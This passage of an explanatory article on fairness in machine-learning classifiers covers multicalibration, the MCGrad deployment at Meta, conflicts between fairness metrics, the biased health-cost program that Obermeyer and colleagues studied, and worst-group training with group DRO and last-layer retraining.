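Each step still requires finding a group where the predictions are off. A computer can check all 15,624 groups from the earlier six-attribute example, but not, say, every group that a small decision tree over hundreds of attributes could describe.

The alternative is to train a second model to predict the first one's residuals. If the second model predicts them better than chance, it has found cases where the first is systematically wrong. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, which uses simple learners such as ridge regression and decision trees. It needs only the original classifier's outputs and a fairly small set of labelled cases. It searches separately among the cases the classifier originally labelled positive and those it labelled negative, since false positives and false negatives may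 have different causes. The separate searches also help keep the corrections from greatly increasing the error in any group the learner can identify where the classifier was already accurate.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this learning step is unavoidable, because achieving multicalibration for a family of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning for that family. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever membership in some group in the family does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can do this quickly for every family. In practice, when the search finds no group with wrong predictions, the predictions may be right in every group, or the second model may be too weak to find the group where they are wrong.

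Checking somebody else's predictor can be harder than building a good one. Okoroafor (2026) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that for some families of groups, even approximating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. The standard error measure adds up the errors at all scores for a single group, so an auditor has to find one group on which the predictor does badly across many scores. Swap multicalibration, a stricter measure, allows a different group at each score. An auditor can then search each score separately, which is feasible if a learner can find the worst group at each one. A regulator could use the stricter test, since any predictor that passes it also passes the standard one.

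### How much data it takes

Recent work measures the error over the whole population:

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal G}\ \sum_v \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(x)\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)=v\}\,(v - y)\,\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and $\mathbf 1\{f(x)=v\}$ picks out cases with score $v$. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts earlier results to this measure and settles how fast the data requirement grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

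| Goal | Cases needed grow with | Halving the error multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration for everyone together | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | 128 |
| Multicalibration, 2022 algorithm | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 8 |

The best possible rate omits logarithmic factors and assumes that the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With a small fixed number of groups, a developer can split the population into every combination of memberships and estimate one average for each, as in the table of 400 patients. The requirement then grows only with $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the number of combinations can double with every added group. An algorithm that achieves the best rate avoids this doubling because its requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which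 only doubles from 1,000 groups to a million.

The April 2026 algorithm's predictions are partly random, so the same patient could receive two different scores. It also has to go through the groups one at a time. Okoroafor's algorithm, published in October, can give each patient a fixed score and accesses the groups only through a learner. It needs about $D/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $D$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the family's complexity. An algorithm that can list the groups needs about $1/\varepsilon^3 + D/\varepsilon^2$. For $D = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 800,000 cases compared with 48,000. Okoroafor proved that for sufficiently complex families, no algorithm with only this access to the groups can do much better.

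These cases need reliable labels, which can be hard to get in medicine, where doctors may confirm that some people have a disease but never test most of the others. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) showed how to estimate the residuals from confirmed patients and an unlabelled sample of the population. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and 30% of confirmed patients are women with a score of 20%. Then 3% of the population are ill women with that score. If women with that score make up 12% of the population, their true risk is 3/12, or 25%, so the score is 5 percentage points too low. The calculation requires knowing how common the disease is, and the confirmed patients must be typical of everyone who has it.

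### Does correction help in practice?

Kim and colleagues tested Multiaccuracy Boost on gender classification from photographs, a partly simulated diagnosis task and income prediction. In all three, the original model did well overall but poorly on some minority groups. The corrections improved accuracy both for those groups and overall, although the algorithm was not given group membership. Improving a group's accuracy without this information can work only when other features are correlated with membership. On the photographs, the search worked better with image representations from a separately trained network than with the classifier's own, as also happened in slice discovery.

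The largest independent test was less favorable. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on tabular data about people, such as census and credit records. They defined 10 to 20 groups per dataset and measured the calibration error in the worst group. The table shows results, in percentage points, for a US survey of medical care. Isotonic regression is a standard method that fits one rising curve from scores to risks and ignores groups. The game-based algorithm, a later design, treats multicalibration as a contest between two players.

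| Model | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |

Models that were already well calibrated overall, such as the neural network, did not improve significantly. Naive Bayes, a simple method known for overconfident scores, improved greatly. But isotonic regression provided most of that gain without using any groups. The correction algorithms were also sensitive to their settings.

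Correction was more useful on images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six tests. The largest of these improvements was from 7 points to 2, for a network that detects cancer in tissue images, and the smallest was from 6 points to 4.3, for a program that detects toxic comments.

Theory helps explain why ordinary training sometimes suffices. Training reduces a measure of error, and a predictor that is wrong on average in some simple group still has error to remove. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) examines whether minimising error is enough. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, point out that the positive answer assumes an ideal training procedure that nobody can run. In their tests, with about 50 groups in each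 task based on census data, ordinary training often left errors that correction removed.

Jin and colleagues also avoid dividing scores into ranges, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies as part of what makes correction difficult in practice. Narrow ranges contain few cases, while wide ones blur the predictions. They instead fit many small decision trees, each of which can ask one question about the score and one about group membership. Their theorem limits the remaining multicalibration error to

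$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \epsilon_{\text{round}}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is how much a second run would still lower the squared error, and $\epsilon_{\text{round}}$ is the cost of rounding the scores for the test. If a second run would gain only 0.0001 and rounding costs nothing, the error is at most 1 point. A developer can estimate the first quantity by running the method again.

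Correction can lower accuracy because it needs labelled cases that would otherwise have helped train the model. On mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by reserving 40% of the cases for correction and the highest accuracy by reserving 10%. Accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points between the two. The proof that correction lowers squared error still holds, because it assumes the starting model is fixed.

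Setting data aside is especially harmful for small groups. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, used up to 81 groups at a time, as many as 55 of which made up less than 0.25% of the population. They combined correction with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples into new ones. This improved the ratio of balanced accuracy to calibration error by up to 14% on average. A version of Mixup designed for fairness made results worse in nearly every experiment.

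There is little evidence from clinical risk scores. Halevy and colleagues mention that researchers used the original algorithm to adjust forecasts of covid-19 mortality. In 2024, Hansen and colleagues knew of only two studies that had examined the practical problems of multicalibration, and both used small models or only one or two datasets.

### Deployment at Meta

The largest known use is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company has applied to hundreds of models, which together make more than a million corrected predictions per second. Engineers had struggled to define the groups they wanted to protect, so the method needs only a list of attributes. It fits decision trees to the attributes and the model's current score, uses the result as the new score, and repeats. It stops when another round no longer helps on held-out data, so it may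 make no corrections at all.

Tax and colleagues compared it with other methods on 11 public datasets:

| Method | Average reduction in error, automatically generated groups | Average reduction in error, fewer than 15 chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Original algorithm | 1% | 36% |

The two middle methods in the second column, Jin and colleagues' method and the original algorithm, received the chosen groups as input. MCGrad received only the attributes that define those groups, yet did slightly better on average.

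These results seem to contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often good enough. The difference in measures may be part of the explanation. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the calibration error, while Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the statistical evidence for an error. With three million cases, even a tiny error produces strong evidence. MCGrad's reduction was 93% on one of the two largest datasets, but only 4% and 3% on the two smallest. A developer could therefore see a large improvement on Tax and colleagues' measure when the size of the error has barely changed.

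MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, on 24 of 27 models in live tests at Meta. On a second platform, it improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models. Both results cover all cases together, and Tax and colleagues do not report calibration by group for the live models. The deployment therefore shows that the method is practical and commercially useful, but not how much it helped the worst-served groups. They also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the population changes later, and they have not tested it on images or text.

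### What the guarantee leaves out

Calibrated predictions can be uninformative. If women were the only group in the family, a program could give all 200 women in the example a risk of 40% and be perfectly calibrated for them, although their true risk was 10% on one scanner and 70% on the other. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a similar example of a bank that assigns everyone in a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, which hurts the members who are likely to repay. Adding "women on the portable scanner" to the family forces the program to distinguish between the women by scanner, whereas adding only "portable scanner" doesn't always do so.

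Something like this may have happened in Hansen and colleagues' test on medical care. The original algorithm ended with the same calibration error and accuracy (83.5%) whichever model it started from, which suggests that the selected settings used all the data for correction and left none for training. A program that always predicted a negative would be about 83% accurate, because about 17% of people in the dataset are positive cases. The uncorrected neural network was 86.4% accurate.

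Somebody also has to choose the family of groups, or at least the attributes that define them, so the guarantee can fail to cover groups defined by a property nobody recorded. Adding groups strengthens the guarantee but requires more data, and including every possible group would require perfect predictions.

The recent results give small groups little protection because the error limit $\varepsilon$, like aggregate accuracy, applies to the whole population. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a group with 2% of the cases could still have an error of 50 percentage points. The original definition limits the error within each group, but it covers only groups above a minimum size, and lowering that minimum requires more data.

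Nor does a correct average risk guarantee correct answers. Kim and colleagues proved a limit on a group's classification error that holds if some rule in the family nearly matches the true labels there:

$$\text{error in group } g \le \frac{2(\alpha + \tau)}{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the group's share of the population, $\alpha$ is the limit on the average residual measured over the whole population, and $\tau$ is how far the rule is from the labels. With $\alpha$ and $\tau$ both at 0.005, the group's error is at most 20% if it makes up a tenth of cases. If it makes up only 2%, the guarantee allows an error of up to 100%.

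### Competing with the best model for each group

Multi-group learning gives a guarantee about classification error itself. Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona proposed it in 2021. The developer chooses a family of groups $\mathcal G$ and a collection of models $\mathcal H$, and looks for a single classifier $f$ that does almost as well in every group as the best model for that group:

$$L_g(f) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L_g(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal G$$

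where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, for example its error rate. The best model can differ from group to group, and the groups can overlap.

This rules out the uninformative predictor. If the program gives every woman a risk of 40% and answers yes above 50%, it answers no for all 200 women and is wrong about the 80 who are ill, an error of 40%. A model that answers yes for portable scans and no for fixed ones is wrong about 10 women scanned on the fixed scanner and 30 on the portable one, an error of 20%. If the collection includes that model, the classifier's error for women can be at most $20\% + \varepsilon$.

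Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu described a simple algorithm for this problem. It starts with any model and looks for a group in which another model from the collection does better by more than $\varepsilon$. It then adds the rule "for members of this group, use this model" to the top of a list. A new patient gets the answer from the first rule that applies. A rule added later for portable scans can override an earlier one for women and make women's results worse again. If it does, the algorithm adds another rule for women.

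This process must end because each rule lowers the overall error rate by more than the group's share of cases times $\varepsilon$. If every group has a share of at least $\gamma$, the list can have at most $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ rules. With a minimum share of 5% and $\varepsilon$ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 1,000 rules.

The guarantee doesn't ensure low error on a group if every model in the collection does badly on it, a weakness it shares with Agarwal and Zhang's excess-error rule. For example, if every model has an error of 40% on CT scans without contrast dye, a classifier with the same error meets the requirement.

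## Does a gap between groups mean the classifier is at fault?

A gap between groups does not by itself show that a classifier is at fault. Suppose everyone in group A has a 5% risk of a disease, everyone in group B has a 40% risk, and no other available data help predict who will get it. The best possible predictor gives each person their true risk. With a threshold of 50%, it predicts no disease for everyone, so its expected accuracy is 95% on group A and 60% on group B. No other rule using the same data would have higher expected accuracy on either group.

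More generally, if $r(x)$ is the true probability of the condition given the inputs $x$, the best possible accuracy in group $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r(x),\,1-r(x))\;\big|\;x \in g\big]$$

The best possible accuracy in a group is low when many members have risks near 50%. It also depends on the inputs. If a new blood test perfectly separated ill people from healthy ones, the best possible accuracy in group B would rise from 60% to 100%.

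Auditors can't observe $r(x)$, but they can sometimes find someone who does better than the classifier with the same inputs, which shows that it falls short of the limit. Radiologists found all 12 cancers that the mammography program missed on Philips scans, which suggests that the program was at fault. If nobody does better, the classifier may have reached the limit, or everyone may be missing the same signs.

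### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues worked out what gaps to expect from the best possible predictor. For each of four simple ways in which groups can differ, they asked whether a given score, such as 30%, would correspond to the same true risk in every group. They also asked whether false positive and false negative rates would be the same in every group. The answers depend on whether the model's inputs identify a person's group.

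| Difference | Example | Equal if the model doesn't know the group | Equal if the model knows the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group is older, but people of the same age have the same risk | Meaning of scores | Meaning of scores |
| Outcome shift | Ages are the same, but an unrecorded exposure raises the risk in one group | Neither | Meaning of scores |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Error rates | Meaning of scores |
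| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but causes different symptoms | Neither | Meaning of scores |

None of these cases guarantees equal accuracy, so even with a perfect dataset and an ideal model, there would usually be a gap on some measure.

Label shift shows why the two properties conflict. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people in both groups. If 10% of the first group and 50% of the second are ill, half of the first group's positive results are correct, compared with 90% of the second's. A model that uses group membership can correct for this by assigning higher risk estimates to the second group. But then more of that group's members, both ill and healthy, pass a shared threshold, so the error rates no longer match.

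Leaving out group membership can cause harm. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. A man is usually more likely to commit a future violent crime than a woman with a similar criminal record, so a score that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk and encourage judges to treat them too harshly.

### When the data leave people out

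All of this assumes that the data represent the people the classifier will be used on. If the chance of entering the dataset depends only on the inputs or the group, the best predictor that uses group membership still gives correct risks for the whole population. If that chance depends only on the outcome, the predicted risks are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same true risk in every group. If it depends on the outcome together with the group or the inputs, neither property is guaranteed.

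One of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of negative cases in both groups, but only 50% of positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the selected data would show a risk of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model trained on these data would underestimate risk in both groups, and by more in the second. The model would appear well calibrated on a test set selected in the same way, so an auditor can't detect the problem without knowing how cases entered the data.

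### Comparing like with like

Weighted evaluation shows how much of a gap between groups comes from differences in their mix of cases. In this invented example, a classifier is less accurate for older patients, and group B has a higher proportion of them. The brackets show each age band's share of the group.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% (80% of patients) | 80% (20%) | 92% |
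| Group B | 95% (20%) | 75% (80%) | 79% |
| Group A, weighted to match B's ages | 95% (20%) | 80% (80%) | 83% |

To match group B's ages, the auditor gives each older patient in group A a weight of 4 and each younger one a weight of 1/4. Group A's accuracy then falls from 92% to 83%. The difference in ages therefore accounts for 9 points of the 13-point gap, and 4 points remain between patients of similar age. The 2018 face audit used similar reasoning in its image-quality check, which looked at South African portraits separately.

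If only 1% of group A were over 60, each of those patients would count 80 times, and a few unusual ones could determine the result. Pfohl and colleagues avoid such extreme weights by comparing each group with the whole population, weighted to resemble that group.

Which variable the auditor should match on depends on how the groups differ. For a model that isn't given the group, matching on the inputs accounts for the gap under covariate shift, and matching on the true condition accounts for it under label shift. Neither kind of matching is enough under outcome or presentation shift.

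Pfohl and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each type of difference. They then compared racial and ethnic groups using California survey records to predict two outcomes, one of which was whether a person earned more than $50,000. This was true of 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people. A program that always answered no would be correct for about 80% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people, so we should expect accuracy to differ between the groups. Weighting by the inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and including a person's group as an input improved the model's predictions only slightly.

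The other outcome was whether a low-income person had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and knowing the group improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same inputs therefore seem to have different chances of coverage depending on their group, though the analysis can't show why.

A gap that weighting explains may still be the developer's fault. In the example, the classifier might reach 90% accuracy on older patients if its training data had included more of them. That would raise group B's accuracy most, yet the weighted comparison attributes 9 points of the gap to age. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Under covariate shift, even a very poor model that doesn't know the group performs equally well for people with the same inputs.

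### Equal scores can hide harm

A classifier can also pass a comparison between groups because the recorded answers are wrong. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill but doctors have diagnosed only 60 of them. A classifier that reproduces the records exactly has a measured sensitivity of 100% and a true sensitivity of 60%.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this kind of problem in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was in the top 3%.

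The program did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%.

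The health system spent $1,801 less per patient each year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

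Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data and looked at the top 3% of patients by score. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was worse at finding high-cost patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

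Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors made the final decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the program would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the predictions were good. An auditor needs a second measure of the outcome to see the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the same case to test AEquity, a tool that compares candidate labels, and found that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased one. But the candidates must already include a better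 label. Such a label can be hard to find in criminal justice, where records show who was arrested rather than who committed a crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, and that some developers therefore predict arrests for violent crime, where this bias is probably smaller.

### Why fairness metrics disagree

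Even with correct labels, a classifier can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. In this invented example, a classifier's positive results are equally likely to be correct in two groups, and it misses the same share of ill people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Ill people flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 | 40 |
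| Share of flagged people who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Group A's false positive rate is four times as high because it has more ill people and fewer healthy ones. For every 100 ill people the classifier finds, it flags 25 healthy people in both groups, but these are a larger share of the healthy people in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

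$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

where $p$ is the base rate, PPV is the share of positive answers that are right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier can't make the other three quantities equal in both.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, the program whose scores for Black and white defendants ProPublica had compared. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If positive answers were equally reliable in both groups and the false negative rates matched, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

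A similar conflict affects risk scores before anyone chooses a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a score that is calibrated in each group. They also require ill people to have the same average score $s_1$ in both groups, and healthy people the same average score $s_0$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

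$$p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\,(1-s_1) = (1-p)\,s_0$$

For given values of $s_1$ and $s_0$, only one base rate satisfies this equation, so the groups must have the same base rate. The exception is a perfect predictor, with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues) shows that calibration is compatible with equalising one type of error across groups, but not both.

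Equalising both types of error has its own drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score used on two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 50% for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and brings its false negative rate close to the first group's. But the classifier then flags someone in the second group with a 35% risk and not someone in the first with a 45% risk. The figures also imply that only about 54% of its positive predictions in the second group would be right, compared with 73% in the first.

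In face recognition, metrics can give conflicting results simply because they summarise the same errors differently. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false match rate from 1% to 0.1% in one group and from 0.1% to 0.001% in another. The difference between the groups shrinks from 0.9 to about 0.1 percentage points, but the ratio grows from 10 to 100.

A 2026 study by the testing company Fime and several French research institutions compared 19 fairness metrics on four public collections of faces. Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* describes how the researchers introduced problems of known severity by degrading images in stages, removing set proportions of a group's data and tightening the threshold. A useful metric had to change steadily as the problem got worse and give consistent results across groups.

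No metric was the most reliable in every condition. Measures of relative inequality were more informative when the threshold changed, and measures of the separation between true and false matches were more relevant when poor images affected it. Versions of the error measures in the ISO biometric standard also behaved differently under identical conditions, so two laboratories could both follow the standard and reach different verdicts. Sanon recommends choosing a metric to suit the expected problem. An auditor can use this advice to choose a metric that will detect a change, but not to decide which errors do the most harm.

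### Does the cause of a gap matter?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that gaps in error rates are a poor test for discrimination. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, a program that estimates everyone's risk correctly will have different error rates for each group. Forcing those rates to match can mean treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk, or high-risk people in the other as low-risk. They prefer to treat people with similar risks alike, using the most accurate estimates available. Pfohl and colleagues want evaluators to state their causal assumptions and check what explains a gap before they interpret it.

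Others consider the gap itself the problem. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define bias as a difference in performance between groups, whatever its source. They stress that when a program wrongly declares a patient healthy, the patient gets no treatment when it is most needed. The same reasoning applies to wrongful arrests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after a face recognition program matched him to the suspect. He would have lost those months whether the false match came from scarce training data or from a real resemblance.

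Some researchers accept part of both arguments. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration crucial for a risk score, but think it may be important to know that innocent people in one group get higher scores. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes a program that underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups. The paper attributes the program's failure on some fairness tests to the high rate of autism in the sample, but warns clinicians about the bias and tells them not to rely on the program alone.

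The causal argument is persuasive about blame and about which remedies would do harm, but it doesn't establish that a classifier is fit for use. In the example at the start of this section, the best possible predictor misses every ill person in group B. Its developers did nothing wrong, but a hospital still shouldn't use it to rule out the disease in that group. Pfohl and colleagues themselves say that fairness depends on the effects of using a model and that even an accurate model can cause harm.

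However, a high error rate doesn't prove that a group would be better off without the classifier. That depends on what would happen to the same people without it. If doctors working alone were right about only 55% of group B, a program with 60% accuracy could be an improvement, depending on which errors each made.

### Which decisions depend on the cause

| Decision | Does it depend on the cause? | Why |
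|---|---|---|
| Repair the classifier | Yes | Shifted scores call for a new threshold, a learned shortcut for retraining, and a skewed label for a different label |
| Collect data | Yes | More cases help if the group was rare in training, but if the inputs carry too little information, developers need a new measurement |
| Restrict its use | Partly | The error rate shows that a restriction is needed, and the cause shows which cases it should cover |
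| Do not deploy it | Mostly no | The choice depends on the error rate, the harm from each error and the alternatives |

Collecting more data can waste money if the developers have misjudged the cause of the gap. A million more patient records would not have corrected the health-cost program, because they would have contained the same skewed costs. More CT scans without contrast dye might help a tumour detector a little, but injecting the dye would probably help more.

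A restriction can also cover the wrong people. In the weighted example, a hospital that stopped using the classifier for group B would withdraw it from younger members, for whom it is 95% accurate, and keep using it for older members of group A, for whom it is 80% accurate. Restricting it by age would fit the problem better. But if the hospital doesn't yet know that accuracy varies by age, it can suspend the classifier for everyone in group B while it investigates, provided those patients have a better alternative.

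A team can decide not to deploy a classifier without knowing what caused the gap, but it needs a trustworthy measure of error. If the recorded label is skewed, as in the health-cost case, the results by group may look acceptable even when the classifier should not be deployed.

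## What happens when a classifier is trained for its worst group?

Developers can train a classifier to do as well as possible on its worst group. In the best-known tests, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by a few points. Simpler methods achieve much of the same gain. The gains are less reliable when a group has very few examples, and they don't always extend to groups or places that nobody measured.

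### Learning the background instead of the bird

The Waterbirds dataset is the standard example of shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't part of the task. In its training images, Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds and 95% of the waterbirds on water backgrounds.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
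|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. A neural network can also memorise those 240 images, which brings its training accuracy to 100% but doesn't help it recognise a new waterbird on land.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that such networks still learn what the birds look like. They trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network could tell the birds apart but gave the background too much weight. However, its earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, gave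 it an advantage.

The same failure can occur with medical images. *SpurCon* (2026) reports that a baseline model tested on photographs of skin lesions had higher average accuracy than the paper's own method but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### Giving the worst group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that grows with how wrong the network's answers are. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the highest average loss in any group:

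$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\;\big|\;g\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $\ell$ is the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives every group an equal weight at the start and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
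3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose there are two groups and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the loss stays at 2 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the first group's weight rises from 50% to 87% after ten draws from each. If the first group's loss later falls below the second's, weight shifts back toward the second group.

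With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, the hair-colour task. The networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalised large parameters much more heavily than usual or stopped training early.

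| | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
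| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy, because a network that can't memorise the exceptions gets the lowest average loss by fitting the large groups. Only regularisation combined with group DRO worked well on both datasets.

Small groups still did worse on new images than on training images. With the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, small groups gained at the expense of large ones.

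When the worst group is tiny, such a gain can come with many more errors on everyone else. After a wider search for good settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered the average from 94.9% to 92.9%. If blond men, who are just under 1% of the images, were the worst group both times, the network made about seven new errors on other people for every additional blond man it got right. A hospital might accept seven more false alarms for each additional tumour found, but not seven more missed tumours.

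### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

A developer can also discard data until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, but among those images the background no longer predicts the bird. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that this method averaged 78.8% worst-group accuracy over four datasets, compared with 80.5% for group DRO, and trained about seven times faster.

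*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce a simple linear classifier's worst-group error when extreme cases are fairly common. The classifier's boundary depends on a few unusual cases, and a larger group supplies more of them.

Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the data and trained the network in the ordinary way, then replaced only its last layer, which combines the features the network has learned into an answer. They fitted the new layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The sentence task asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. They compared worst-group accuracy as follows:

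| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Equal-sized groups | Training and validation data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

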